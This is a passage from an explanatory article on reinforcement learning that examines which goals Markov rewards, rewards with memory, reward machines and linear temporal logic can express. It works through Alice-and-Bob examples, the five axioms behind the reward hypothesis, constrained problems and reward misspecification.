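| s1 after a1 | 0 | 1 |
| s1 after a2 | 1 | 0 |

Each reward depends only on the current state and action, so the reward function is Markov again. The split is also the repair Abel and colleagues had in mind when they suggested treating a failed linear program as a sign that the state is missing something.

The extra bit also lets Alice list the allowed actions in s1 separately for each action in s0, so she can exactly realise all 15 sets of the original four policies, up from nine. For "anything but p22", she gives −1 for a2 in "s1 after a2" and 0 for everything else. Then p22 gets −4.737 and the other three policies get 0, so Bob no longer has a reason to prefer closing both doors to closing one.

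The robot that has to circle an obstacle needs to remember which way it last moved. This raises the number of states from 8 to 17, with two for each square and one for the start, where it has not moved yet. If Alice gives 0 for a first step in either direction and for each step that continues in the same direction, and −1 for anything else, both full circuits get 0 and shuttling between two squares gets −9.

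One bit of memory can sometimes replace many rewards. In the loop with ten states, Alice needed 512 rewards with minimum levels to accept exactly the policies that take a2 in an odd number of states. With memory, she only has to record whether the number of a2 actions so far in the current round is odd or even, which takes 19 states instead of ten. She then gives a reward of 1 at the end of each round if the total is odd.

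### The two policies or the pattern they share

Splitting s1 also changes which policies exist. The three-state environment has eight deterministic policies, but they produce only the four original behaviours, because each policy reaches only one of the two versions of s1. With a stochastic policy, Bob can choose his action in s0 by tossing a coin, then take the opposite action in s1. No memoryless policy in the original loop could produce this behaviour. The policy wasn't in Alice's set, but it is also optimal because it earns 1 on every visit to s1.

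In the original loop, the behaviour that always switches has the same expected discounted visits as tossing a separate coin in each state: 2.632 for each action in s0 and 2.368 for each action in s1. Therefore, no threshold on a Markov reward can separate the two. The reward with memory gives 4.737 to always switching and 2.368 to tossing separate coins. Subramani and colleagues make the general point in an appendix that, once policies can use memory, two of them can have the same visitation vector but different expected returns under a history-dependent reward.

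Did Alice want the two policies, or the pattern they share? If she only wanted different actions on each trip from s0 to s1, the new policy is as good as the old ones. If she wanted Bob to choose an order and keep to it, her reward is too permissive. She should then compare every action with the one before it, in s0 as well as in s1. Subramani and colleagues use a reward of this kind for their version of the task, in which the agent starts in a random state. In the two-state loop, the two rewards give these start values:

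| Bob's behaviour | Compare actions in s1 only | Compare actions at every step |
|---|---|---|
| p12 or p21 | 4.737 | 9 |
| Coin in s0, then the opposite in s1 | 4.737 | 6.868 |
| Separate coins in s0 and s1 | 2.368 | 4.5 |
| p11 or p22 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing at every step takes five states, because Alice also has to split s0 according to Bob's last action and keep a separate start state. Even then, Bob can toss a coin at the start to choose between p12 and p21, then follow that policy throughout. No reward can rank this below both policies, since its value is the average of theirs. Alice probably has no reason to object, because she accepts every individual run.

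Memory also solves the date-format problem from the section on rock, paper, scissors, where no number of thresholds could exclude a program that picks one of the three formats at random each time. A reward of 1 for each later date that matches the first date's format excludes that program. A program that keeps to one format gets 9, while one that picks at random gets 3 on average.

### When only the reward has a memory

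Alice could also leave Bob's states alone and keep the memory on her side. Bob then sees only s0 and s1, and the same action in s1 sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. If he takes a2 with probability x in s0 and y in s1, his start value is

4.737 × (x × (1 − y) + (1 − x) × y).

This is highest only at p12 and p21, the set she asked for, but it makes learning harder. If Bob starts by flipping a fair coin in each state to choose his action, changing either probability alone leaves his value at 2.368, so a method that improves a policy by following the slope can't improve his until chance moves it off the midpoint. With the split state, he can improve immediately by taking a2 more often in "s1 after a1".

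Rock, paper, scissors shows how much depends on whether Bob shares the memory. Suppose Alice pays 1 after the third play if the first three moves were all different. A memoryless policy earns this with a probability of

6 × (chance of rock) × (chance of paper) × (chance of scissors),

which is highest, at 2/9, when all three chances are 1/3. So among memoryless policies the uniform one is the only optimum, which no Markov reward could achieve. If Bob can remember his moves, however, he'll play rock, paper and scissors in a fixed, predictable order and collect the reward every time.

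### Writing the memory as a formula

Designing the extra states by hand gets difficult in larger problems. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) automates this. The designer writes formulas about the past in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "previously", "once", "always in the past" and "since". Each formula has a numerical reward, which the agent receives at every step where the formula is true. In the paper's opening example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it.

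The algorithm works backwards to find what each state must record. For the formula "Q is true now, and P was true two steps ago" to be true at this step, "P was true one step ago" must have been true at the last step, and P must have been true at the step before that. So each expanded state has to record whether P was true one step ago, and some also have to record whether it was true two steps ago. If P and Q are the only facts about the world and every state can follow every other, the four original states become 12 expanded states.

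The algorithm then builds the expanded environment from the start states outwards, adding only combinations of state and label that can occur. Bacchus and colleagues proved that every run has the same probability and rewards in the expanded environment as in the original. An optimal policy for the expanded environment is therefore optimal for the original problem, even among policies that can use the whole history. Bob can update the labels from the states he sees, so he doesn't need to observe them.

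Later papers approached the same problem with other tools. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) focuses on rewards that are "regular" functions of the history, meaning those a device with finite memory can compute. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022), by Abel, Barreto and colleagues, returns to the question. Its title describes the mismatch between Alice and Bob, since Alice's reward depends on the past but Bob's learning method expects one that doesn't.

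### Reward machines

A reward machine is a common finite-memory device with a finite set of memory states, a rule for moving between them after each step, and a reward that depends on the memory state. *Reward Machines* (2020), by Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues, describes these machines in detail. In one example, a robot earns 1 for reaching an office, but if it breaks a decoration on the way, the machine moves to a final state that ends the episode with no reward. A machine with a single memory state is an ordinary Markov reward. The machine that compares every action in the loop with the one before has three memory states: no action yet, last action a1, and last action a2.

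Alice trains Bob in a combined environment that has one state for each pair of environment state and memory state. *Skill Machines* (2022) explains that the reward is Markov in this combined environment, so standard methods such as Q-learning can learn from it.

Reward machines can't count without limit. Suppose Bob has a single state and Alice wants to reward him whenever he has taken a1 and a2 equally often so far. Suppose also that the machine has k memory states and Bob starts by taking a1 between 1 and k + 1 times. Two of these k + 1 starts, say 3 times and 5 times, must leave the machine in the same memory state. If Bob then takes a2 three times, Alice should reward him after the first start but not the second, yet the machine gives the same reward in both cases. In the terms of *Reward Machines*, a machine can express a history-dependent reward only if the reward sorts histories into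 finitely many classes, each described by a regular expression.

### Goals as true-or-false statements about a whole run

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the future rather than the past. Its formulas use the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", and each formula is true or false of an infinite run. A policy's score is the probability that its run makes the formula true.

For the different-actions task, Alice can require that Bob's next action always differ from his current one. Then p12 and p21 score 1, and p11 and p22 score 0. Subramani and colleagues use nearly this formula, but their printed version omits "always", so it checks only the first two actions. The omission doesn't matter for the four deterministic policies, because they repeat their first two actions forever, but it matters for others. If Bob flips a fair coin in each state, he satisfies the printed formula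 with probability 1/2 and the full formula with probability 0.

The full formula also gives Bob 0 if he repeats an action even once. If he follows p12 but slips once in a thousand steps on average, he is certain to repeat an action eventually, so he scores the same as under p11. The reward that compares each action with the one before would give him nearly 9.

*Skill Machines* describes how to convert some LTL formulas into reward machines that pay 1 when the agent completes the task. It assumes that actions have predictable effects, so that maximising reward also maximises the chance of success. Without that assumption, discounting can favour a policy that is less likely to succeed. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, one route has an 80% chance of reaching the goal at once, and another is certain to reach it five steps later. The risky route has the higher expected reward, 0.8 compared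 with 0.9^5, or 0.59, although the safe route is more likely to satisfy the LTL formula.

### Which orderings each approach misses

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, including Markov rewards, reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL). For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether the first can produce every ordering of memoryless policies that the second can, in every finite environment.

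Markov rewards can't express the different-actions ordering, which reward machines and LTL both can. But LTL can't express a much simpler ordering, one that ranks three deterministic policies first, second and third in an environment with no randomness. Each of these policies produces a single run, so its score is 0 or 1. A Markov reward expresses this ordering easily, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for three actions.

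This result's apparent conflict with *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) arises because the two works compare different things. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls reward machines less expressive than LTL because they can't express conditions on infinite sequences. But a reward machine can give runs many different values, which matters as soon as Alice wants more than two ranks.

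Another of Subramani and colleagues' examples shows an ordering that LTL can express and reward machines can't. Bob starts in s0, where a1 keeps him and a2 moves him permanently to another state. Alice ranks "never leave" first, and ranks all policies with any chance of leaving equally below it. The LTL formula "never reach the other state" gives exactly this ordering. If Bob has the same small chance of leaving at every step, he is certain to leave eventually, so his score is 0. Compare a reward of 1 for each a1 in s0, with a discount of 0.9:

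| Chance of leaving at each step | LTL score | Start value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.901 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.083 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The start value approaches 10 as the chance of leaving shrinks. Under any other reward, it likewise approaches the value of never leaving, because rewards far in the future count for almost nothing and a policy with a tiny chance of leaving almost certainly stays until then. Now suppose some reward gave every policy that might leave the same value c. Never leaving would then also be worth c, so Alice's first choice would tie with the rest.

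This argument holds however much memory the reward uses, so it rules out every bounded discounted reward, even one that depends on the full history. But it's a weak objection to using rewards in practice. In Alice's ordering, leaving immediately is no worse than leaving after a billion steps on average, and few designers would insist on that. If she only wants "never leave" to be the only acceptable policy, the Markov reward in the table already makes it the only optimum. LTL's trouble with three ranks doesn't affect acceptable sets either, since they need only two.

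Subramani and colleagues conclude that no approach is both the most expressive and easy to optimise. They didn't measure how hard each one is to optimise, but they suspect the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

### Choices that never occur in the same run

Memory helps with the different-actions task because Bob makes both choices in one run. Suppose instead that a program decides on one loan application per run, and the applicant is equally likely to come from group A or group B. Alice accepts policies that treat the groups alike, by approving both or rejecting both. Any reward, however much history it uses, gives a value to each of four runs: approving A, rejecting A, approving B and rejecting B. Each policy's start value is the average of the values of its two runs. The two accepted policies together use each run once, and so do the two rejected policies. Both pairs therefore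 have the same average start value, so again no threshold can separate the accepted policies from the rejected ones.

Two Markov rewards with minimum levels would separate the four deterministic policies, as in the two-state loop. Alternatively, Alice could let each run cover many applicants and record the last decision for each group, so that one history contains both choices.

### More states, and knowing what to record

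The number of states can grow very quickly. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of rewarding the agent if P was true n steps ago. The agent has to remember whether P was true at each of the last n steps, which takes 2^n labels, or 1,048,576 for 20 steps. No construction uses fewer labels, because each of those histories leads to a different pattern of future rewards.

Bob can at least avoid relearning the same facts for every label, because the robot circling the obstacle moves between squares in the same way whatever its memory contains. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* uses this fact in an algorithm called QR-MAX, which learns the environment's transitions separately and handles the history-dependent reward with a reward machine.

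Knowing what to record is harder for Alice, and the formulas in *Rewarding Behaviors* show how easily she can get it wrong. If she rewards the robot whenever it delivers coffee and someone has asked for coffee earlier, every delivery after a single request earns a reward. To reward only the first delivery after each request, she must also require that there has been no delivery since the request. If the coffee also has to arrive while someone still wants it, she needs a time limit, and the state must then record how long ago the request was made.

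## What the cases have in common: the axioms behind reward maximisation

Each failure so far had its own proof, but most break one of a few general rules about preferences. These rules come from work on the reward hypothesis, Sutton's proposal that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates the hypothesis to 2004. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

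Bowling and colleagues neither accept nor reject the hypothesis. They work out what a goal must be like for it to hold.

### Goals as preferences over histories

In this framework, Alice ranks histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and lotteries over histories, such as a coin toss between two of them. Her ranking doesn't depend on the environment, which only determines which lotteries Bob's policies can produce. She ranks policies indirectly, preferring one to another if, from some number of steps onwards, she always prefers the lottery it produces.

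A Markov reward assigns a number to each observation-action pair. Each pair also has its own discount between 0 and 1, which multiplies all later rewards. A discount of 0 ends the episode.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that some reward and discount of this form reproduce Alice's preferences over lotteries if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The revised paper comes with a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

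### The five axioms

Suppose a robot delivers a parcel, which may arrive on time, late or broken.

Completeness means that Alice can compare any two outcomes. She may be indifferent between a late parcel and an on-time one in a scratched box, but she can't decline to compare them. Transitivity means that if she prefers "on time" to "late" and "late" to "broken", she also prefers "on time" to "broken".

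Independence means that the choice between two lotteries doesn't depend on any part they share. If Alice prefers "on time" to "late", she must also prefer a coin toss between "on time" and "broken" to a coin toss between "late" and "broken".

Continuity means that for any outcome between two others in a ranking, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for certain. Alice ranks "late" between "on time" and "broken". Suppose she finds "late" exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of "on time" and a 10% chance of "broken". If we give "broken" a utility of 0 and "on time" a utility of 10, then "late" has a utility of 9.

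These are the four standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

Under the fifth axiom, temporal indifference, adding the same step to the start of histories must scale all of Alice's preferences between them by the same factor, the step's discount. If waiting a minute has a discount of 0.9, Alice's preference for history A over history B must be 0.9 times as strong when both come after a minute's wait.

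A ranking doesn't contain strengths, so Bowling and colleagues express this through lotteries. Alice must be indifferent between these two:

- a 52.6% chance of "wait, then A" and a 47.4% chance of B
- a 52.6% chance of "wait, then B" and a 47.4% chance of A

The first percentage is 1/(1 + 0.9). Suppose waiting is worth 1, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. Then "wait, then A" is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and "wait, then B" is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Both lotteries have an expected value of 7.16.

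### From the axioms to a reward

The proof is short once we have von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Take the utility function u that it provides, and shift it so that the empty history has a utility of 0. Define the reward r(t) of a step t as the utility of the history that contains only that step. Now apply temporal indifference to a history h and the empty history. With γ(t) as the discount of step t, this gives

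u(t, then h)/(1 + γ(t)) + 0 = r(t)/(1 + γ(t)) + γ(t) × u(h)/(1 + γ(t)).

Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) leaves

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Applying this equation repeatedly, first to h and then to what remains of it, turns the utility of any history into a discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, if utility has this form, then u(t, then A) − γ(t) × u(A) equals r(t) for every A. This difference is therefore the same for A and B, and rearranging gives temporal indifference. The other four axioms follow because Alice ranks lotteries by expected utility.

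Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the reward from Alice's comparisons. It finds utilities from break-even gambles, then calculates each discount by comparing a step with the same step taken twice. If one step is worth 10 and two are worth 19, the discount is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9. The published formula divides by the reward, so it doesn't work for a step with a reward of 0. For such a step, Alice could instead measure how much it changes the value of some other history.

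Without temporal indifference, the other four axioms still let Alice define a reward function. She can reward Bob at each step t with the change in utility it causes, u(h, then t) − u(h), where h is the history before t. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each one may depend on everything that came before, so the reward function needs memory.

### Discounts that differ between steps

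The theorem builds on Pitis, who argued that a single fixed discount is too restrictive for rational preferences. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the values of the low path and four routes with jumps make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order, and other fixed discounts fail too.

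Pitis proved that there is always a reward with a fixed discount that gives the optimal policy its correct value. The errors therefore affect only worse policies, whose values matter if Bob doesn't reach the optimum.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from a simpler axiom, that preferences are memoryless. This means that adding the same step before two histories never changes which one Alice prefers. Together with the four standard axioms, memorylessness implies that each step has a reward and a factor that multiplies the future return. Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if discounts may be greater than 1. Their statement makes a small mistake by also allowing a discount of 0, since a step with that discount makes Alice indifferent between all continuations, which breaks memorylessness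 unless she was already indifferent. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoid this with an exception for events that end a run.

Variable discounts help with some of the earlier cases. In the two-state loop, Alice couldn't make p11, p12 and p21 all optimal without making p22 optimal too. She can if a2 keeps its discount of 0.9 and a1 has a discount of 0 in both states, which in effect ends the run as soon as the robot closes a door. She sets rewards of 1 for a1 in s0, 10/9 (about 1.111) for a1 in s1 and 0 for a2. Then p11 and p12 get 1 immediately, p21 gets 0.9 × 10/9 = 1 one step later, and p22 gets 0.

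The different-actions task remains impossible. Lowering an action's discount from 0.9 to 0.45 affects start values in the same way as giving the action a 50% chance of ending the run, and the earlier proof for two policies that differ in both states covers all transitions, including ones that may end the run.

### Which rule each case breaks

| What Alice wants | What it breaks | Would a reward with memory help? |
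|---|---|---|
| To rank policies that differ only in a state Bob never visits | Policies with identical outcomes tie | No |
| Different actions in the two states | Temporal indifference | Yes |
| One date format throughout | Temporal indifference | Yes |
| Equal treatment of two groups, with one loan applicant per run | Independence | No |
| Rock, paper and scissors equally often, with one play per run | Independence | No |
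| The most reward within a limit on average risk | Independence, continuity | No |
| Safety strictly before reward | Continuity | No |
| Never to leave a state, with any chance of leaving equally bad | Finite histories determine preferences | No |

The axioms aren't needed to explain the never-visited case. Both policies produce the same lottery over histories, so Alice can't rank one above the other if her preferences concern histories.

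In the different-actions task, Alice prefers a2 to a1 in s1 if Bob has just taken a1 in s0. Temporal indifference then implies that she prefers a2 to a1 in s1 when nothing comes before it. But if Bob has just taken a2 in s0, she prefers a1, which implies the opposite. In their explanation, Bowling and colleagues mention only the histories that begin with a1. These aren't enough for a contradiction, because Alice might prefer a2 in s1 whatever came before.

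Alice's preferences satisfy the other four axioms, since she can assign a utility of 1 to a pair of different actions and 0 to a pair of equal ones, and rank lotteries by their average utility. This is why memory solves the problem. Pitis gives a general way to build the memory, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and Alice ranks all continuations the same way after both. In the loop, this splits s1 into "after a1" and "after a2". In other problems, it can produce infinitely many states.

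The loan case is similar, except that chance rather than time separates the two choices. Alice prefers approving both groups to approving A and rejecting B. Both policies approve A, so independence implies that approving B is better than rejecting B. She also prefers rejecting both groups to rejecting A and approving B, which implies that rejecting B is better.

Alice's preference in rock, paper, scissors violates independence because she ranks a lottery above every outcome it can produce. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) removes this conflict by applying independence only to randomness in the environment, not to Bob's own random choices. An entropy bonus then follows from the axioms instead of violating them. The narrower axiom would still rule out the loan preference, because the random choice of applicant is part of the environment.

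Alice may still have a suitable reward when her preferences break an axiom, because the theorem concerns her ranking of all possible lotteries and a particular environment may offer only a few of them. With safety first, for example, a large enough penalty ranks every deterministic policy correctly in a finite environment, even though no single reward can represent her preferences in general.

### Constraints and the outcomes that didn't happen

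Constrained problems are a well-known challenge to the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues test them on an environment where Bob chooses L or R twice. A base reward and a second reward give these totals:

| History | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Alice wants the highest expected base reward, as long as the expected second reward is at least 0. She prefers a coin toss between RL and RR to LL for certain, because the coin toss meets this limit and LL doesn't. The coin toss has an expected base reward of 0.5 and an expected second reward of 0, while LL has a second reward of −1.

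Now replace half of each option with RR:

| Lottery | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25% RL, 75% RR | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% LL, 50% RR | 0.5 | 0 |

Both lotteries meet the limit, so Alice prefers the one with LL. Adding the same outcome to both options reversed her preference, which violates independence.

RR has a second reward of 1, so the paper's example for continuity is wrong to use it as an option that violates the limit. Using LR instead repairs the example. Alice's best option is then a coin toss between RL and RR, her middle option is a coin toss between LR and RR, and her worst is LR. If we mix even a little LR into the best option, the expected second reward falls below 0 and the mixture ranks below the middle option. With no LR, it ranks above, so no mixture ranks equal to the middle option.

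The failure of independence also makes Bob's plans unstable. Suppose a fair coin decides whether he gets RR automatically or chooses for himself. Before the toss, his best plan is to choose LL if he gets the choice, because an even chance of RR and LL stays within the limit on average. Once he gets the choice, LL alone would violate the limit, so he'd rather switch to the coin toss between RL and RR.

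In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues propose that what serves a goal after some history shouldn't depend on pasts that never happened. They think this principle is harder to reject than independence, and constrained problems violate it.

The principle is convincing if Bob acts once, but less so if Alice's limit covers many runs. Suppose she manages a fleet of delivery vans with a limit on average emissions. How much one van may emit depends on what the others emit, and the other vans' journeys actually happen. The instability is then a reason for Bob to keep to the original plan, not evidence that Alice has no coherent goal.

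Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with the same feature. Bob starts on the left with some probability and otherwise on the right, and only his first step counts. On the left he can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. If he starts on the right, he earns 1 on both. Alice wants Bob to maximise the main reward while keeping the average second reward at 0 or above.

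If Bob starts on the left 80% of the time, he should move right on 25% of those occasions. If he starts there 60% of the time, he should move right on 67%. So the best behaviour on the left depends on how often he would have started on the right.

Combining the rewards with a fixed weight doesn't produce this behaviour. If the second reward has weight w, moving right earns 1 − w and staying earns 0. If w is below 1, Bob always moves and violates the limit. If w is above 1, he never moves. If w is exactly 1, he is indifferent, so he has no reason to prefer moving 25% of the time to any other rate.

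Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with such constraints, but that methods for single rewards remain useful. A program can raise the weight when Bob violates the limit and lower it when he is comfortably within it. In the post's simulation, the policy settles at the right mixture only if the weight adjusts faster than the policy. If the policy adjusts faster, it keeps swinging between its extremes.

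### Do living things satisfy the axioms?

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that biological goals violate two of the axioms. One is completeness, which they say fails because evolution does not rank organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers. They describe survival as a minimum standard that gives no complete ordering.

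But a minimum standard does give a complete ordering with two ranks, "survives" and "doesn't survive", because completeness allows any number of ties. To show that completeness fails, Hamidi and Deacon would need an agent that can't compare two of its own outcomes. The absence of a ranking between species doesn't show that such an agent exists.

Their argument against independence is stronger. An animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk within a budget, which is a constrained problem of the kind above. But they base the budgets on lethal limits, such as the body temperature an animal can survive, and a lethal limit applies to what actually happens in one life, not to an average over possible lives. A utility function can represent such a limit without violating independence by assigning 0 to every history that crosses it, though the reward may need to depend on the animal's condition.

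### Are goals about outcomes or behaviour?

Bowling and colleagues hold that goals concern outcomes, so they don't count every demand on policies as a goal. An observation by Abel and Ho supports this view. Experimenters can test whether a rat has a goal or only a habit by moving the water in a maze. A rat with the goal of reaching water will change its route. A set of acceptable policies contains routes but not the reason for them, so it can't be used to work out a new route when the water moves.

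This view handles the never-visited case well, because there Alice asks for a difference that can't affect any outcome. It doesn't justify dismissing the different-actions task, which she can state entirely in terms of histories. That preference breaks only temporal indifference, the fifth axiom, and it isn't irrational to want the second action to depend on the first. The axiom describes when a reward can do without memory, so a goal that breaks it can still make sense.

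The loan case is harder to reconcile with Bowling and colleagues' axioms. Most people would call equal treatment a reasonable aim, but it compares what Bob does for one applicant with what he would have done for another. If each run covers many applicants, Alice can restate the aim as a preference over outcomes. If each run covers only one, she has to give up either the independence axiom or the aim.

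Skalse and Abate describe another kind of task that depends on what didn't happen: "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could have done, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". They prove that Markov rewards typically can't express such tasks. Two robots may follow identical paths, one past an open door and one past a locked door, and only the first obeys the instruction. In a known environment, Alice can list the states with no way back and penalise entering them. But she has to write a new list whenever someone locks a door, so this reward doesn't express the instruction.

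Pitis noticed the same ambiguity in rankings of trajectories, since it's unclear whether people judge a trajectory by what happened or by what could have happened. Pitis therefore defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, so which trajectory will follow is still uncertain.

Bowling and colleagues point out that several rewards can express more than a single reward only by violating at least one axiom. In the different-actions task, Miura's several thresholds reject p11 and p22 but accept a coin toss between them. If Alice is indifferent between the two rejected policies, independence requires her to be indifferent between either one and the coin toss, so the thresholds violate independence. A reward with memory keeps independence because it gives the coin toss a value of 0, like p11 and p22. Preferences over the same four policies can therefore violate either independence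 or temporal indifference, depending on whether we judge the policies by average visits or by whole histories.

### Reasonable goals that a reward can't match

Skalse and Abate argue that ordinary Markov rewards cannot express many useful tasks, including risk-averse ones. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher average return.

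Some risk-averse preferences require memory of past earnings, and so violate temporal indifference. Suppose her utility is the square root of Bob's total. The certain 5 then has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble an expected utility of 1.66, so she prefers the certain 5. But if Bob has already earned 100, the values become 10.247 and 10.268, and she prefers the gamble.

Other risk-averse preferences don't need memory if the discount can vary. Suppose the original returns aren't discounted, and Alice's utility is 1 − e^(−0.1 × total). She still prefers the certain 5, by 0.393 to 0.334, and past earnings never change such choices. She can give each payment of 5 a reward of 0.393 and a discount of 0.607. Two payments then earn 0.393 + 0.607 × 0.393 = 0.632, which is the utility of a total of 10. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, who keep the discount fixed.

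Penalising variance causes a different problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, Bob first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If Alice's score is the average total minus three times its variance, he should choose the opposite of what he received, which always gives a total of 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to temporal indifference and say that a larger state can solve it. If the state includes what Bob received, Alice can reward this best policy, but she still can't reproduce her whole ranking, because penalising variance also violates independence. A certain total of 2 scores 2 and a certain 0 scores 0, so independence requires a coin toss between them to rank above a certain 0, but the coin toss scores 1 − 3 × 1 = −2.

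Vamplew and colleagues (2022), whom Shakerinava and colleagues cite, argue that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour in safety-critical settings. The three-action safety case supports this only in part, because a large enough penalty makes the safest action optimal. The stronger objection to a single reward is that Alice may not know how large the penalty has to be.

Abel and Ho treat rewards as a language for expressing preferences over policies, so they don't have to decide what counts as a goal. Two rewards mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking, and an impossible task is a preference that no reward can express. They regard Bowling and colleagues' way of deriving policy preferences from histories as a natural choice, but one of several.

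This account fits all the cases in the table, including those where Alice wants a pair of rewards or a reward with memory. But it doesn't explain why being unable to express equal treatment seems a real loss, while being unable to rank two policies that always behave identically does not. To explain that difference, we need something like Bowling and colleagues' focus on outcomes, though perhaps with a broader idea of what an outcome is.

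### No suitable reward, or the wrong one?

If Bob does something Alice didn't want, it may be because no Markov reward expresses her preference, or because one does and she wrote a different one. His behaviour alone may not show which explanation is true.

In the three-action safety case, suppose Alice sets the penalty for an accident at 500. The risky action B then gets 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5, the safe action A gets 1, and Bob chooses B. Alice can fix this by raising the penalty above 900, which makes A optimal. In the different-actions task, no choice of the four rewards works, so she needs to add memory, use several rewards or change what she asks for. In a small environment, she can use the linear program from the section on computing rewards to check whether a suitable reward exists.

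Satisfying all five axioms guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but not that Alice will find it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that wrongly combine how good a state is in itself with how useful it is for earning rewards later. It proves that maximising such a reward can lead to a policy that does badly under the true reward.

For example, suppose a robot is holding a parcel. Delivering it gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and the discount is 0.9. Holding the parcel is useful only because it makes delivery possible, but Alice also gives a reward of 0.2 for every step the robot holds it. Holding the parcel forever is then worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while delivering it at once is worth 1, so the robot never delivers it. A reward for delivery alone would have been enough to make the robot deliver the parcel.
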